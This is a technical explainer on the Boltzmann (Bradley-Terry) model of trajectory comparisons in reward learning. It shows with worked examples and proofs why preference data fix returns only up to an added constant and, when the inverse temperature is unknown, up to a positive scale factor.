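# Scale and offset ambiguity of trajectory returns under Boltzmann comparison models

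## How the Boltzmann model turns trajectory comparisons into returns

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down a suitable reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensors, but it is unclear which function. A person can recognise good scrambling on sight, so researchers show people two behaviours at a time, ask which is better, and use the answers to estimate a number for each behaviour.

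The usual way to infer returns from trajectory comparisons is the Boltzmann comparison model, also known as the Bradley-Terry or logistic model. It assumes that people mostly choose the trajectory with the higher return, and make more mistakes when the two returns are close. The inferred returns have no natural zero (the offset ambiguity) and no natural unit (the scale ambiguity), much as the same temperature is 10 degrees in Celsius and 50 in Fahrenheit. The scale is also confounded with the amount of noise in the person's choices, which is unknown too.

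### Trajectories, returns and judges

A trajectory is a finite or infinite sequence of states and actions that is compared as a single behaviour. A state is the situation at one step, and an action is what the agent does there. The judge is the person or AI model that labels one of two trajectories as better. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the trajectories were one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots. The judges were mostly contractors, who took three to five seconds per comparison on average and compared several hundred to several thousand pairs per task.

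The return G is the number that the model assigns to a whole trajectory. Most often it is a discounted sum of step rewards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write it as

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Here R is the reward for moving from one state to the next by a given action, and the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.5, three steps with rewards 2, 2 and 4 have a return of 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Christiano and colleagues used no discount for their short clips, which is the same as setting γ = 1.

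A return need not be a sum of step rewards. For example, for the instruction "reach the key before the door", let G be 1 for a trajectory that obeys it and 0 for any other. One agent starts in a hall, walks to the key and back, then to the door and back. A second agent starts in the same hall but visits the door first and then the key, returning to the hall after each. Both make the same moves in a different order, so any undiscounted sum of step rewards gives them equal returns, although only the first agent followed the instruction. Adding "has already visited the key" to the state could fix this. Jeon, Milli and Dragan, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, avoid the issue by defining the reward directly on whole trajectories. The comparison model needs only one number per trajectory, however that number is obtained.

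A comparison label is the judge's answer to one query. Christiano and colleagues stored each label as the two segments and a pair of weights, with all the weight on the preferred segment, or half on each if the judge called them equally good. They discarded pairs that the judge could not compare. For the basic model, we can assume that the judge always picks one segment.

### The choice rule

Under the Boltzmann comparison model, the judge chooses trajectory A over trajectory B with probability

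P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(A) − G(B)))).

The inverse temperature β, which is always positive, sets how sharply the choice probability responds to a difference in return. The term comes from statistical physics, where a hot system occupies its states almost regardless of their energy and a cold one settles into the lowest-energy state. When β is near zero, the judge chooses almost at random. As β grows without limit, the judge always picks the trajectory with the higher return, so a label preferring A to B becomes the inequality G(A) ≥ G(B), which is how Jeon and colleagues treat the limiting case.

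The rule is easier to handle in log-odds. If p is the probability that the judge chooses A, the odds are p/(1 − p) and the log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), with the natural logarithm. Solving the formula above for the exponent gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = β(G(A) − G(B)).

An even choice has log-odds of zero, and every unit of return difference adds β to them.

The example from here on uses three trajectories, A, B and C, with returns of 6, 4 and 1, and β = 0.5. A's return is 2 higher than B's, so the log-odds that the judge chooses A over B are 0.5 × 2 = 1, which gives a probability of about 0.731. B's return is 3 higher than C's, so the log-odds of choosing B over C are 1.5 and the probability is about 0.818. A's return is 5 higher than C's, so the log-odds of choosing A over C are 2.5 and the probability is about 0.924.

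The log-odds for A over C are the sum of the other two, 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. This holds for any three trajectories under the model, because return differences add up in the same way, and it restricts how a judge can behave. Suppose the judge compares each of the three pairs once, independently. The probability of the cycle A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.731 × 0.818 × 0.076, or about 0.045. The opposite cycle, A over C, C over B and B over A, has probability 0.924 × 0.182 × 0.269, also about 0.045. If a judge produced one cycle more often than the other in the long run, that would refute the model for any choice of returns and β. The ambiguities in the model's returns remain even when the model is exactly right.

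Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who worked on chess and documented it in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom it is named, rediscovered it in 1952. In its early decades the model had little to do with machines; Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, lists food technology, marketing research and sports competition as the main fields of application for such methods. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 from an axiom about choice, which implies that the odds between two options don't depend on what other options are available. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues brought the model into deep reinforcement learning to describe choices between trajectory segments.

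In their version, a neural network assigns a reward to every step, and a clip's return is the sum of its rewards. The formula converts each pair of returns into a predicted choice probability. Training adjusts the network to make the judges' recorded labels as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to those labels. A tie contributes half of each answer's term to the loss. Their formula omits β, which is equivalent to setting β = 1.

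Christiano and colleagues modified the rule by assuming a 10% chance that the judge answers at random. Human raters sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious, but the logistic curve approaches certainty as the difference in returns grows. With this correction, the probability of preferring A over C in the example would be 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.924, or about 0.88, and the log-odds would no longer equal β times the difference in returns.

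### Where the logistic curve comes from

Nothing so far explains why the curve should be logistic. One answer, in a tradition that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927, is random utility. The judge has no direct access to the return and works from a noisy impression of it. On seeing A, the judge forms the value U(A) = G(A) + ε(A), where ε(A) is random noise. B gets its own independent noise, and the judge picks whichever noisy value is larger. Thurstone took the noise to be normal, which gives a slightly different curve. The Boltzmann model follows exactly if the noise has a Gumbel distribution with scale 1/β:

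P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−βx)).

The derivation, which Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits to Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley, takes a few lines. Write a = exp(βG(A)) and b = exp(βG(B)). Adding G(A) to the noise shifts its distribution, so that

P(U(A) ≤ x) = exp(−a exp(−βx)),

and likewise for B with b in place of a. Differentiating gives the probability density of U(A) at x, which is aβ exp(−βx) exp(−a exp(−βx)). The judge chooses A when U(A) lands at some value x and U(B) falls below it. Adding up over all x,

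P(A over B) = ∫ exp(−b exp(−βx)) · aβ exp(−βx) exp(−a exp(−βx)) dx.

The two double exponentials merge into one, with a + b in the exponent. Now multiply and divide by a + b:

P(A over B) = a/(a + b) · ∫ (a + b)β exp(−βx) exp(−(a + b) exp(−βx)) dx.

The integrand is the density of U(A) with a + b in place of a. This is the density of another shifted Gumbel variable, so it integrates to 1. That leaves a/(a + b), and dividing the numerator and denominator by a gives the Boltzmann model, 1/(1 + exp(−β(G(A) − G(B)))).

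In this derivation, β determines how noisy the judge's impressions are. Gumbel noise of scale 1/β has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β, so at β = 0.5 the judge's impression of each trajectory is typically off by roughly 2.6. The true gap between A and B is only 2, which is why the judge picks B more than a quarter of the time.

Hamilton and colleagues report a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh for why the noise might be Gumbel. The distribution of a sensation tends to the normal if the sensation averages many small stimuli, but for many common kinds of stimulus it tends to the Gumbel if the sensation follows the strongest one. This is suggestive at best as psychology, but the formula does not depend on it. Jeon and colleagues derive the same rule without assuming noisy impressions. They assume a judge who accepts coming within some margin of the best return on average, and take the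 most random choice behaviour that meets this standard, so a wider margin means a lower β.

The same formula also allows different interpretations of where the randomness comes from. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), each annotator is perfectly consistent but has private biases, and the randomness comes from which annotator receives the query. Under this interpretation, 1/β measures disagreement among annotators, whereas under Thurstone's it measures inconsistency in one person's judgments.

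Yellott proved that choices between pairs cannot show that the noise follows a Gumbel distribution. The judge's choice depends only on the difference between the two noise terms, and several noise distributions produce a logistic difference. Noise that affects both trajectories equally, such as the judge's good mood, cancels out. If the noise terms are independent and the judge also chooses from sets of three, Gumbel is the only distribution that fits.

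### What unlimited data can settle

Yellott's result is a special case of a more general one. A setting of the model is a complete list of returns together with a value of β, and two settings are equivalent if they give the same choice probability for every possible comparison. Equivalent settings also give the same probability for any set of independent labels, because that probability is the product of the individual label probabilities. Labels therefore can't provide evidence for one equivalent setting over another, however many are collected.

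A quantity is identified if it takes the same value in all equivalent settings, so someone who knew every choice probability exactly could work it out. Skalse and colleagues call a reward function partially identifiable when several candidates fit the data equally well even in the infinite-data limit. The limit rules out ordinary statistical error as the cause. With few labels, an estimate of the probability that the judge picks A over B may be far from the true 0.731, and more labels will bring it closer, but they cannot determine the value of a quantity that is not identified.

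A second analyst might claim that A, B and C from the earlier example have returns of 13, 9 and 3 and that β is 0.25. All the differences between returns are then twice as large as before, and β is half as large.

| Pair | Difference, returns 6, 4, 1 | Log-odds at β = 0.5 | Difference, returns 13, 9, 3 | Log-odds at β = 0.25 | Probability of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.731 |
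| B over C | 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.818 |
| A over C | 5 | 2.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.924 |

The two analysts agree on every probability, so more queries about these trajectories could not settle their dispute. They also agree that A is better than B and B is better than C. The probabilities identify this order because the judge chooses the trajectory with the higher return more than half the time in both settings. The analysts disagree about whether A's return is 6 or 13, and about how noisy the judge is. The gaps between returns are larger in the second setting, but the noise in each impression is larger in the same proportion, with a standard deviation of about 5.1 instead of 2.6, so the probabilities are the same.

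The judge can have a particular noise level even if the data do not identify it. Bierlaire makes this point in *Derivation of the logit model* about the same parameter in models of choice among several alternatives.

Each return in the second list is twice the corresponding return in the first, plus 1, so 6 becomes 13, 4 becomes 9 and 1 becomes 3. The next section explains why adding 1 doesn't affect the choice probabilities, and the section after that explains why doubling the returns leaves them unchanged only because β was halved.

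## Why comparisons fix returns only up to an added constant

Suppose someone adds the same number b to the return of every trajectory. The Boltzmann model uses only the difference between two returns, and b drops out of it:

(G(A) + b) − (G(B) + b) = G(A) − G(B).

Adding the same constant to every trajectory's return leaves every choice probability unchanged, whatever β is. With β = 0.5, for example, returns of 7, 5 and 2 for A, B and C give the same choice probabilities as 6, 4 and 1, or as −94, −96 and −99. A negative return is therefore not evidence that the judge considers a trajectory bad.

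Researchers usually pick the constant by convention. Goldberger and Rudi (2026) require all item values to sum to zero in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, which is about finding the best few items with as few comparisons as possible. This turns 6, 4 and 1 into about 2.33, 0.33 and −2.67. *PITA* (2025), a method for steering a language model while it generates text, instead subtracts the value of one reference answer. With C as the reference, the returns become 5, 3 and 0.

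### Any two fitting return functions differ by one constant

We can also show that an added constant is the only freedom left, as long as β is known. Suppose two return functions, G and H, both reproduce the judge's exact choice probabilities. Then the log-odds of choosing A over B equal β(G(A) − G(B)), and they also equal β(H(A) − H(B)). Dividing by β and rearranging gives

H(A) − G(A) = H(B) − G(B).

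The gap between H and G is thus the same for both trajectories in any pair the judge compared. If the judge compared A with B and B with C, the gap is the same at A, B and C, even though nobody compared A with C.

The comparison graph has a node for each trajectory and an edge for each compared pair. It is connected if a chain of edges links every pair of trajectories. In a connected graph, the gap H − G has the same value b for every trajectory, so H = G + b.

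We can find the returns by the same reasoning. If we set C's return to 0, then B's return is 1.5 / 0.5 = 3, because the log-odds of choosing B over C are 1.5 and β = 0.5. The log-odds of choosing A over B are 1, so A's return is 2 higher than B's, at 5. Three trajectories require two comparisons, and n trajectories require n − 1, provided that the comparisons link all the trajectories and the probabilities are exact.

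### A test for whether any returns fit

A judge's choices might not fit any return function. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the condition for a connected graph in which no choice probability is 0 or 1: a fitting return function exists if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Reversing the direction of a comparison changes the sign of its log-odds.

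It is easy to see that the condition is necessary. Going from A to B to C and back to A, the model's log-odds sum to

β[(G(A) − G(B)) + (G(B) − G(C)) + (G(C) − G(A))] = 0,

because every return appears once with a plus and once with a minus. To see that it is sufficient, give one trajectory a return of 0 and work outwards with the recipe above. This could only go wrong if two routes to the same trajectory led to different returns. But going out along one route and back along the other makes a closed loop. Since its log-odds sum to zero, the two routes agree.

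In the running example, the sum is 1 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 0, so the example passes the test. If the judge instead chose A over C with a probability of only 0.818, or log-odds of 1.5, the sum would be 1 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 1, and no returns would fit. The two comparisons involving B would imply that A's return is 5 above C's, but the direct comparison would imply that it is only 3 above. This judge would still rank the trajectories consistently, usually choosing A over B, B over C and A over C, but the strengths of those preferences would be inconsistent.

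For three trajectories, the sum of the log-odds around the loop is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities of the two cyclic patterns of choices. The sum is therefore zero exactly when both patterns are equally likely, which is the earlier requirement.

A graph without loops always passes the test, so the comparisons A–B and B–C alone cannot refute the model. If a judge compares ten trajectories in all 45 pairs, nine comparisons are enough to fix the returns up to a constant, and each of the other 36 could be inconsistent with those nine.

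Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the returns measure what the judge would value on reflection. Xing considers judges with a built-in taste for qualities such as concise answers or familiar formats. If this taste adds a fixed bonus to each item's score, the log-odds still sum to zero around every loop, and the fitted returns include the bonus. Real votes can also fail the test, as the section on judges with different temperatures discusses.

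### One constant for each disconnected group

Suppose the judge compares two more trajectories, D and E, with each other but not with A, B or C. The log-odds of choosing D over E are 2, so D's return is 4 higher than E's at β = 0.5.

| Trajectory | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fitting list of returns | 6 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Another fitting list | 6 | 4 | 1 | 104 | 100 |

In the first list, D is as good as B, while in the second, D and E are both far better than A. So the comparisons don't even identify the order of trajectories from different groups. The earlier proof applies only within each connected part of the graph (each component), so every component has its own free constant. A single comparison between C and D would join the two components and leave one constant for all five trajectories.

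This situation is common in language model training, where a trajectory is a prompt followed by a response, and annotators typically compare two responses to the same prompt. Each prompt then forms its own component. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves that adding a different constant to the returns for each prompt leaves all the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. Similarly, if judges in robotics only compare trajectories with the same starting state, the returns have one undetermined constant per starting state.

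Asking annotators to rank many responses doesn't help either. The usual model for rankings, Plackett-Luce, treats a ranking as picking the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. The probability of each pick is the exponential of the chosen response's return, divided by the sum of the exponentials of the returns for all responses still available. As *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) shows, adding g to every return for a prompt multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by exp(g), which cancels.

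A reward model trained on such labels still outputs a score for every response to every prompt. But the labels contain no evidence that a response with a score of 5 is better than a response to another prompt with a score of 3. The difference between those scores depends on how the network happens to generalise across prompts.

Sun and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't require both responses to share a prompt. With exact probabilities, 999 well-chosen comparisons between prompts would be enough to determine the relative offsets of 1,000 prompts. But judges may not have stable opinions on whether a good limerick is better than a correct tax calculation.

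### From returns to step rewards

Many systems learn rewards for individual steps rather than returns for whole trajectories. Different step rewards can produce the same returns, so step rewards are more ambiguous than returns.

Skalse and colleagues work out how much more. They assume finitely many states, a known discount rate γ strictly between 0 and 1, and full trajectories that are infinite. They treat an episode that ends as staying in a terminal state forever, with zero reward at each step. A fragment is a finite stretch of a trajectory.

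The main source of extra ambiguity is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues studied in 1999. Choose any number Φ(s), called the potential, for each state s, with Φ = 0 for terminal states. Then replace the reward for moving from s to s′ by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent receives γΦ(s′) for arriving in s′ and loses Φ(s′) on the next step, when it leaves. After discounting, the gain and the loss cancel. Over a fragment of n steps from s₀ to sₙ, only the two ends remain:

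G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

For an infinite trajectory, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero, so G′ = G − Φ(s₀).

For example, take the three-step trajectory from the previous section, with rewards 2, 2 and 4, γ = 0.5 and a return of 4. Let the potentials of its four states be 1, 6, 2 and 0, the last state being terminal. The first reward becomes 2 + 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 4, the second becomes 2 + 0.5 × 2 − 6 = −3, and the third becomes 4 + 0 − 2 = 2. The second reward changes from positive to negative, yet the new return is 4 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 3, which is the old return minus the potential of the first state.

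If all starting states have the same potential k, shaping lowers the return of every full trajectory by k. Skalse and colleagues call this k-initial shaping. They also prove that three kinds of data leave different ambiguities. Their two results about comparisons assume that β is known.

| Data | Offset of the returns | What remains open in the step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact returns of all full trajectories from starting states (Theorem 3.7) | None | Shaping with Φ = 0 at every start, and rewards of unreachable transitions |
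| Boltzmann comparisons of all possible fragments (Theorem 3.8) | None | Only rewards of impossible transitions |
| Boltzmann comparisons of all full trajectories from starting states (Theorem 3.9) | One constant | Shaping with the same Φ = k at every start, and rewards of unreachable transitions |

An impossible transition is one the environment never produces. An unreachable transition may be possible, but no trajectory from a starting state contains it. The rewards of both kinds of transition can take any value because they don't affect the returns being compared. The claim that comparisons fix returns up to an added constant relies on the judge's choices having Boltzmann noise, since a noiseless judge would reveal only the order of the returns.

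The proof of Theorem 3.9 starts from the result that comparing every trajectory with one reference trajectory identifies all returns up to a constant. It remains to find which step rewards R′ lower every return by the same constant k when they replace R. For any reachable state s, some route of n steps leads there from a start state. Following that route with a continuation ξ gives a total return of G(route) + γⁿG(ξ). Switching from R to R′ lowers this total by k and changes the route's return by an amount that doesn't depend on ξ. The difference G(ξ) − G′(ξ) must therefore be the same for every continuation from s, and we call it Φ(s).

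Let ξ begin with a step from s to s′ and continue with ξ′. The reward for that step is G(ξ) − γG(ξ′) under R, and G′(ξ) − γG′(ξ′) under R′. The second minus the first is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is potential shaping. At a starting state the route is empty, so Φ = k there.

Most of the ambiguity in the step rewards thus comes from adding them up rather than from using comparisons. In an environment with 1,000 reachable states that are neither starting nor terminal, even exact returns leave 1,000 numbers undetermined. Comparisons add one more, the constant k. If judges only compare trajectories with the same starting state, the potential can differ between starting states, so comparisons add one undetermined number for each starting state.

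*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi et al., 2026) describes translation (adding a constant) as the only invariance when there is a single objective. This is right for returns at a fixed β, but step rewards can have many other equivalent versions (Theorem 3.9).

### Why fragments remove the offset

Theorem 3.8 allows comparisons with an empty fragment, in which the agent is in state s and hasn't moved yet. The return of the empty fragment is a sum with no terms, so it is zero by definition. A fragment with a single step has a return equal to that step's reward. If the judge chooses the single step over the empty fragment with probability p, then

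R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) log(p / (1 − p)).

With β = 0.5 and p = 0.731, the reward is 2. The same kind of comparison gives the reward of every possible transition, so these comparisons rule out both an added offset and any potential shaping.

Comparing fragments of different lengths is enough to remove the offset, so there is no need to show a judge an empty clip, which would be strange. Suppose that two reward functions fit all comparisons of non-empty fragments, so that returns under one are higher by b than under the other. Every single-step reward is then higher by b, which makes the return of a two-step fragment higher by b + γb. But that return can only be higher by b, so γb = 0 and b must be zero. The assumption that a fragment's return is only the discounted sum of its rewards fixes the zero point here.

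A judge might not evaluate fragments by their summed rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards, because the scrape carries a penalty and the crash hasn't happened. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second.

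They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best ones available. Let V(s) be the highest total reward that an agent can still collect from state s. Without discounting or randomness in the environment, a judge who prefers low regret scores a fragment as

G + V(sₙ) − V(s₀).

This is the return after potential shaping with Φ = V. If we applied the single-step formula to such a judge, we would recover the step's advantage, R(s, a, s′) + V(s′) − V(s), instead of its reward, R(s, a, s′). The advantage is zero for the best available action and negative for all others, whatever the original reward was.

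Knox and colleagues collected human comparisons in a grid world and found that regret predicted them better than the sum of rewards did. This weakens the practical case for Theorem 3.8 but does not affect its proof. The two models agree, again without randomness, when both trajectories are complete, start in the same state, and end in terminal states, because V(s₀) is then the same for both and V is zero at the end.

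### A bonus for every step

Without discounting, adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises the return of a T-step trajectory by cT. If two trajectories have the same length, their returns rise by the same amount, so the offset cancels and the judge's choice probabilities don't change.

The bonus also cancels between infinite discounted trajectories. Each of them gains

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ),

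which is 10 for c = 1 and γ = 0.9. This is an instance of potential shaping. Giving every state the potential −c/(1 − γ) adds γΦ − Φ = c to each step. Skalse and colleagues note that such a constant potential remains available even if the reward may not depend on the next state, a restriction that rules out many other kinds of shaping.

The per-step bonus c doesn't cancel between trajectories of different lengths. Suppose A has three steps and B has five, with no discounting and the usual returns of 6 and 4. A bonus of 1 per step raises both returns to 9, so the probability of choosing A falls from 0.731 to 0.5. A bonus of 2 raises the returns to 12 and 14, and the probability falls to 0.269. Exact choice probabilities for this pair would therefore identify c.

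Terminal states have the same effect in the discounted case, because an agent stops collecting the bonus when its episode ends. An episode of T steps gains c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is 2.71 for three steps and about 4.10 for five. The constant potential can't be used here, because the potential of a terminal state must be zero.

Datasets often lack the comparisons that would identify c. Knox and colleagues assume that the two clips in each comparison have equal lengths, which leaves c undetermined. This can matter when an agent uses the learned rewards in a task where it can influence episode length, because a large positive c encourages it to keep going and a large negative c encourages it to finish quickly.

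*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) raises the same problem for learned advantages and suggests a remedy. The remedy is to have the agent keep taking steps forever after an episode ends, in an absorbing state that it can't leave and where each step's reward is fixed at zero. If clips can include these steps, two clips of equal length may contain different numbers of steps from before the end, so a bonus on those earlier steps would no longer cancel.

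### Returns that depend on the whole history

Some returns, such as the return for "reach the key before the door", are not sums of rewards for moving between states. The proof for returns does not require a sum, so it applies to these too. If β is fixed and the comparison graph is connected, the return functions that fit the comparisons are exactly those of the form G + b, where b is the same constant for every history.

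We can still split such a return into steps if the reward for a step can depend on everything that came before. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines rewards this way and adds them up, "with the convention that an empty sum is zero". Comparisons of non-empty histories can't confirm this zero. Suppose a judge compares histories of every length from one step upwards. If we add b to the reward for the first step and leave all later rewards alone, every history's return rises by b, so no choice probability changes.

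This wouldn't work for ordinary step rewards, because the same transition can come first in one fragment and second in another, and it must earn the same reward in both. A reward that depends on the history can be different on the first step, so comparing different lengths no longer removes the offset. To fix the zero point, we must assume that the empty history has a return of zero, and the judge must compare it with at least one other history.

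If judges only compare complete histories, we can also move reward between steps without affecting the comparisons. Let hₜ be the history up to step t, and let Ψ be any function of histories that is zero for the empty history and for every complete one. Without discounting, adding Ψ(hₜ) − Ψ(hₜ₋₁) to the reward for each step t leaves every total the same, because the additions cancel over a complete history. Any two ways of splitting the same totals between steps are related by such a Ψ, where Ψ(hₜ) is the sum of the differences between their rewards up to step t.

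In the key and door example, we could give a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the key before visiting the door, or give that reward on the last step instead. We could also give every agent a reward of 1 on the first step and subtract 1 on the last step if it didn't reach the key first. In all three cases, the return is 1 if the agent reaches the key before the door and 0 otherwise.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends potential shaping to rewards that depend on the history, with a similar condition on the end of an episode. To keep the best policies the same, the final potential must not depend on the agent's current action. In an infinite discounted task, the final potential term vanishes.

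Comparisons of unfinished histories would limit how reward can be redistributed among steps. The reward for step t is G(hₜ) − G(hₜ₋₁), so comparisons between histories of all lengths would determine the reward for every step after the first. This again requires judges to score an unfinished history only by what has happened so far, but the example of the car heading for the wall suggests that they also consider what is about to happen.

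## Why the unit of return cannot be separated from the temperature

The previous section treated β as known. In practice, an analyst has to estimate the judge's β or assume a value for it. When β is unknown, the judge's comparisons leave the unit of the returns undetermined as well as the zero.

### Only the product of β and the return matters

β appears in only one place in the choice rule, where it multiplies the return difference. Take any positive number a, multiply every return by a, and divide β by a. The log-odds of choosing A over B are then

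(β/a)(aG(A) − aG(B)) = β(G(A) − G(B)).

Multiplying every return by a positive constant and dividing β by the same constant changes no choice probability, so any set of labels is exactly as likely as before. In the running example, returns of 12, 8 and 2 with β = 0.25 fit the labels as well as returns of 6, 4 and 1 with β = 0.5. If we doubled the returns and left β at 0.5, the probability of choosing A over B would rise from 0.731 to 0.881.

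A similar problem arises when a program learns from an expert's actions rather than from comparisons. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) points out that a larger assumed reward makes the modelled expert look more skilful, unless the analyst readjusts β.

The factor a must be positive because the model requires a positive β. If β could be negative, returns of −6, −4 and −1 with β = −0.5 would also fit, and the choices wouldn't even determine which trajectory is best.

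The argument holds however G is calculated. If G is a sum of step rewards, multiplying each reward by a constant multiplies G by the same constant. If G depends on the whole history, we can multiply G directly. Suppose that in 90% of comparisons, a judge prefers the agent that reaches the key before the door, so the log-odds are about 2.2. Returns of 1 and 0 with β = 2.2 fit these preferences, and so do returns of 100 and 0 with β = 0.022.

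### All the returns that fit

Scaling and adding a constant are the only changes that preserve the fit. Suppose that G with β and H with β′ both give the judge's exact choice probabilities on a connected comparison graph. For every compared pair,

β′(H(A) − H(B)) = β(G(A) − G(B)).

Rearranging shows that β′H − βG has the same value at A and at B and therefore, as in the previous section's proof, at every trajectory. Dividing by β′ gives

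H = aG + b, where a = β/β′,

for some constant b. This is a positive affine transformation. The second analyst in the first section used a = 2 and b = 1.

If the comparison graph has several components, each has its own b, but they all share the same a as long as the same β applies throughout. In the earlier example, the log-odds were 2 for choosing D over E and 1 for choosing A over B, so the gap between D and E is twice the gap between A and B, even though the comparisons don't show whether D is better than A.

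When β is unknown, comparing fragments of different lengths still fixes the zero but not the unit. If a judge chooses a single step over the empty fragment with probability 0.731, then β times the step's reward is 1. The reward could be 2 with β = 0.5, or 4 with β = 0.25.

For full trajectories, Skalse and colleagues show that a positive affine transformation of the returns corresponds to multiplying the step rewards by a positive constant and applying k-initial shaping, while the rewards of unreachable transitions remain arbitrary. They find exactly the same ambiguity for a noiseless judge who compares lotteries over trajectories (such as a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C) by expected return (Theorem 3.12). Boltzmann comparisons with an unknown β therefore leave the same ambiguity as noiseless comparisons of lotteries.

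### What the fitting returns have in common

All the fitting returns put the trajectories in the same order, because a is positive. They also agree on ratios of differences, since b cancels in each difference and a cancels in the ratio:

(H(A) − H(B)) / (H(B) − H(C)) = (G(A) − G(B)) / (G(B) − G(C)) = 2/3.

We can compute the ratio of A's advantage over B to B's advantage over C from the log-odds alone. It is 1/1.5, or two thirds, in any unit.

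Ratios of the returns themselves are not identified. A's return is 1.5 times B's in the first analyst's list (6 and 4) but about 1.44 times B's in the second's (13 and 9), so saying that A is 50% better than B makes no sense.

The two analysts do agree about gambles. With the first list, a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C has an expected return of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4, which equals B's return. With the second list, the expected return is 0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 3 = 9, which is also B's return.

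This information about the sizes of gaps comes from the judge's mistakes, and Skalse and colleagues caution that it depends heavily on the precise form of the noise. The figure of 2/3 is therefore reliable only to the extent that the logistic curve describes those mistakes accurately.

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) builds the unknown β into its definition of what choices can reveal. It models people who weigh several priorities against each other, and calls two models "scale-free indistinguishable" if they predict the same choices when β can differ between them. A priority's weight counts as identified only if it is the same in any two such models.

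### The information in one comparison

We can also see the ambiguity in the Fisher information, which measures how precisely labels determine unknown quantities. Let Δ be the return difference G(A) − G(B), and let q be the probability that the judge chooses A. Let c be 1 if the judge chooses A and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of one label is

c log q + (1 − c) log(1 − q).

The log-odds are s = βΔ. The derivative of log q with respect to s is 1 − q, and that of log(1 − q) is −q, so the derivative of the log-likelihood is c(1 − q) − (1 − c)q = c − q. By the chain rule, the derivative of the log-likelihood is β(c − q) with respect to Δ and Δ(c − q) with respect to β.

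The entries of the Fisher information matrix are the expected products of these derivatives. The expected value of (c − q)² is q(1 − q), the variance of the label. The table gives the matrix and its values for A and B in the running example (Δ = 2, β = 0.5, q = 0.731).

| | Δ | β |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | β²q(1 − q) = 0.049 | βΔq(1 − q) = 0.197 |
| β | βΔq(1 − q) = 0.197 | Δ²q(1 − q) = 0.786 |

The second row is the first multiplied by Δ/β, which is 4 here. The matrix therefore has rank one, as Xing proves in Proposition 5. A label would give information about either β or Δ if we knew the other, but with both unknown, it only gives information about their product. It gives no information about a change that raises Δ and lowers β by the same small percentage. A thousand labels for this pair multiply every entry by 1,000 but leave the rank at one.

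Comparing more pairs doesn't remove the ambiguity. With three trajectories, A, B and C, the unknowns are the gap between A and B, the gap between B and C, and β. Comparing A with B gives information about one combination of these unknowns, and comparing B with C about another. Comparing A with C adds no third combination, because its log-odds are the sum of the other two. The matrix for all three comparisons therefore has rank two, one less than the number of unknowns. For n trajectories, there are n unknowns and the rank is at most n − 1.

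Xing also considers a judge that tends to choose one option regardless of its return, such as whichever appears first. This tendency adds a third unknown, η, and makes the log-odds η + βΔ. The information matrix for one comparison now has three rows but still has rank one.

### When β is taken as known

Boltzmann comparisons determine the reward scale only if the inverse temperature β is fixed. Skalse and colleagues find no scale ambiguity because they define their comparison data for a given β. Two reward functions then count as equivalent only if they produce the same probabilities with the same β, so the only possible scale factor is a = 1. This is consistent with the conclusion in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) that choices identify only the product of β and the reward scale.

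*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) notes that the Bradley-Terry model fixes the noise distribution, so rewards are identified only up to an added constant. The paper's own model learns a mean reward and a standard deviation for each response, and multiplying all of these by the same positive number leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

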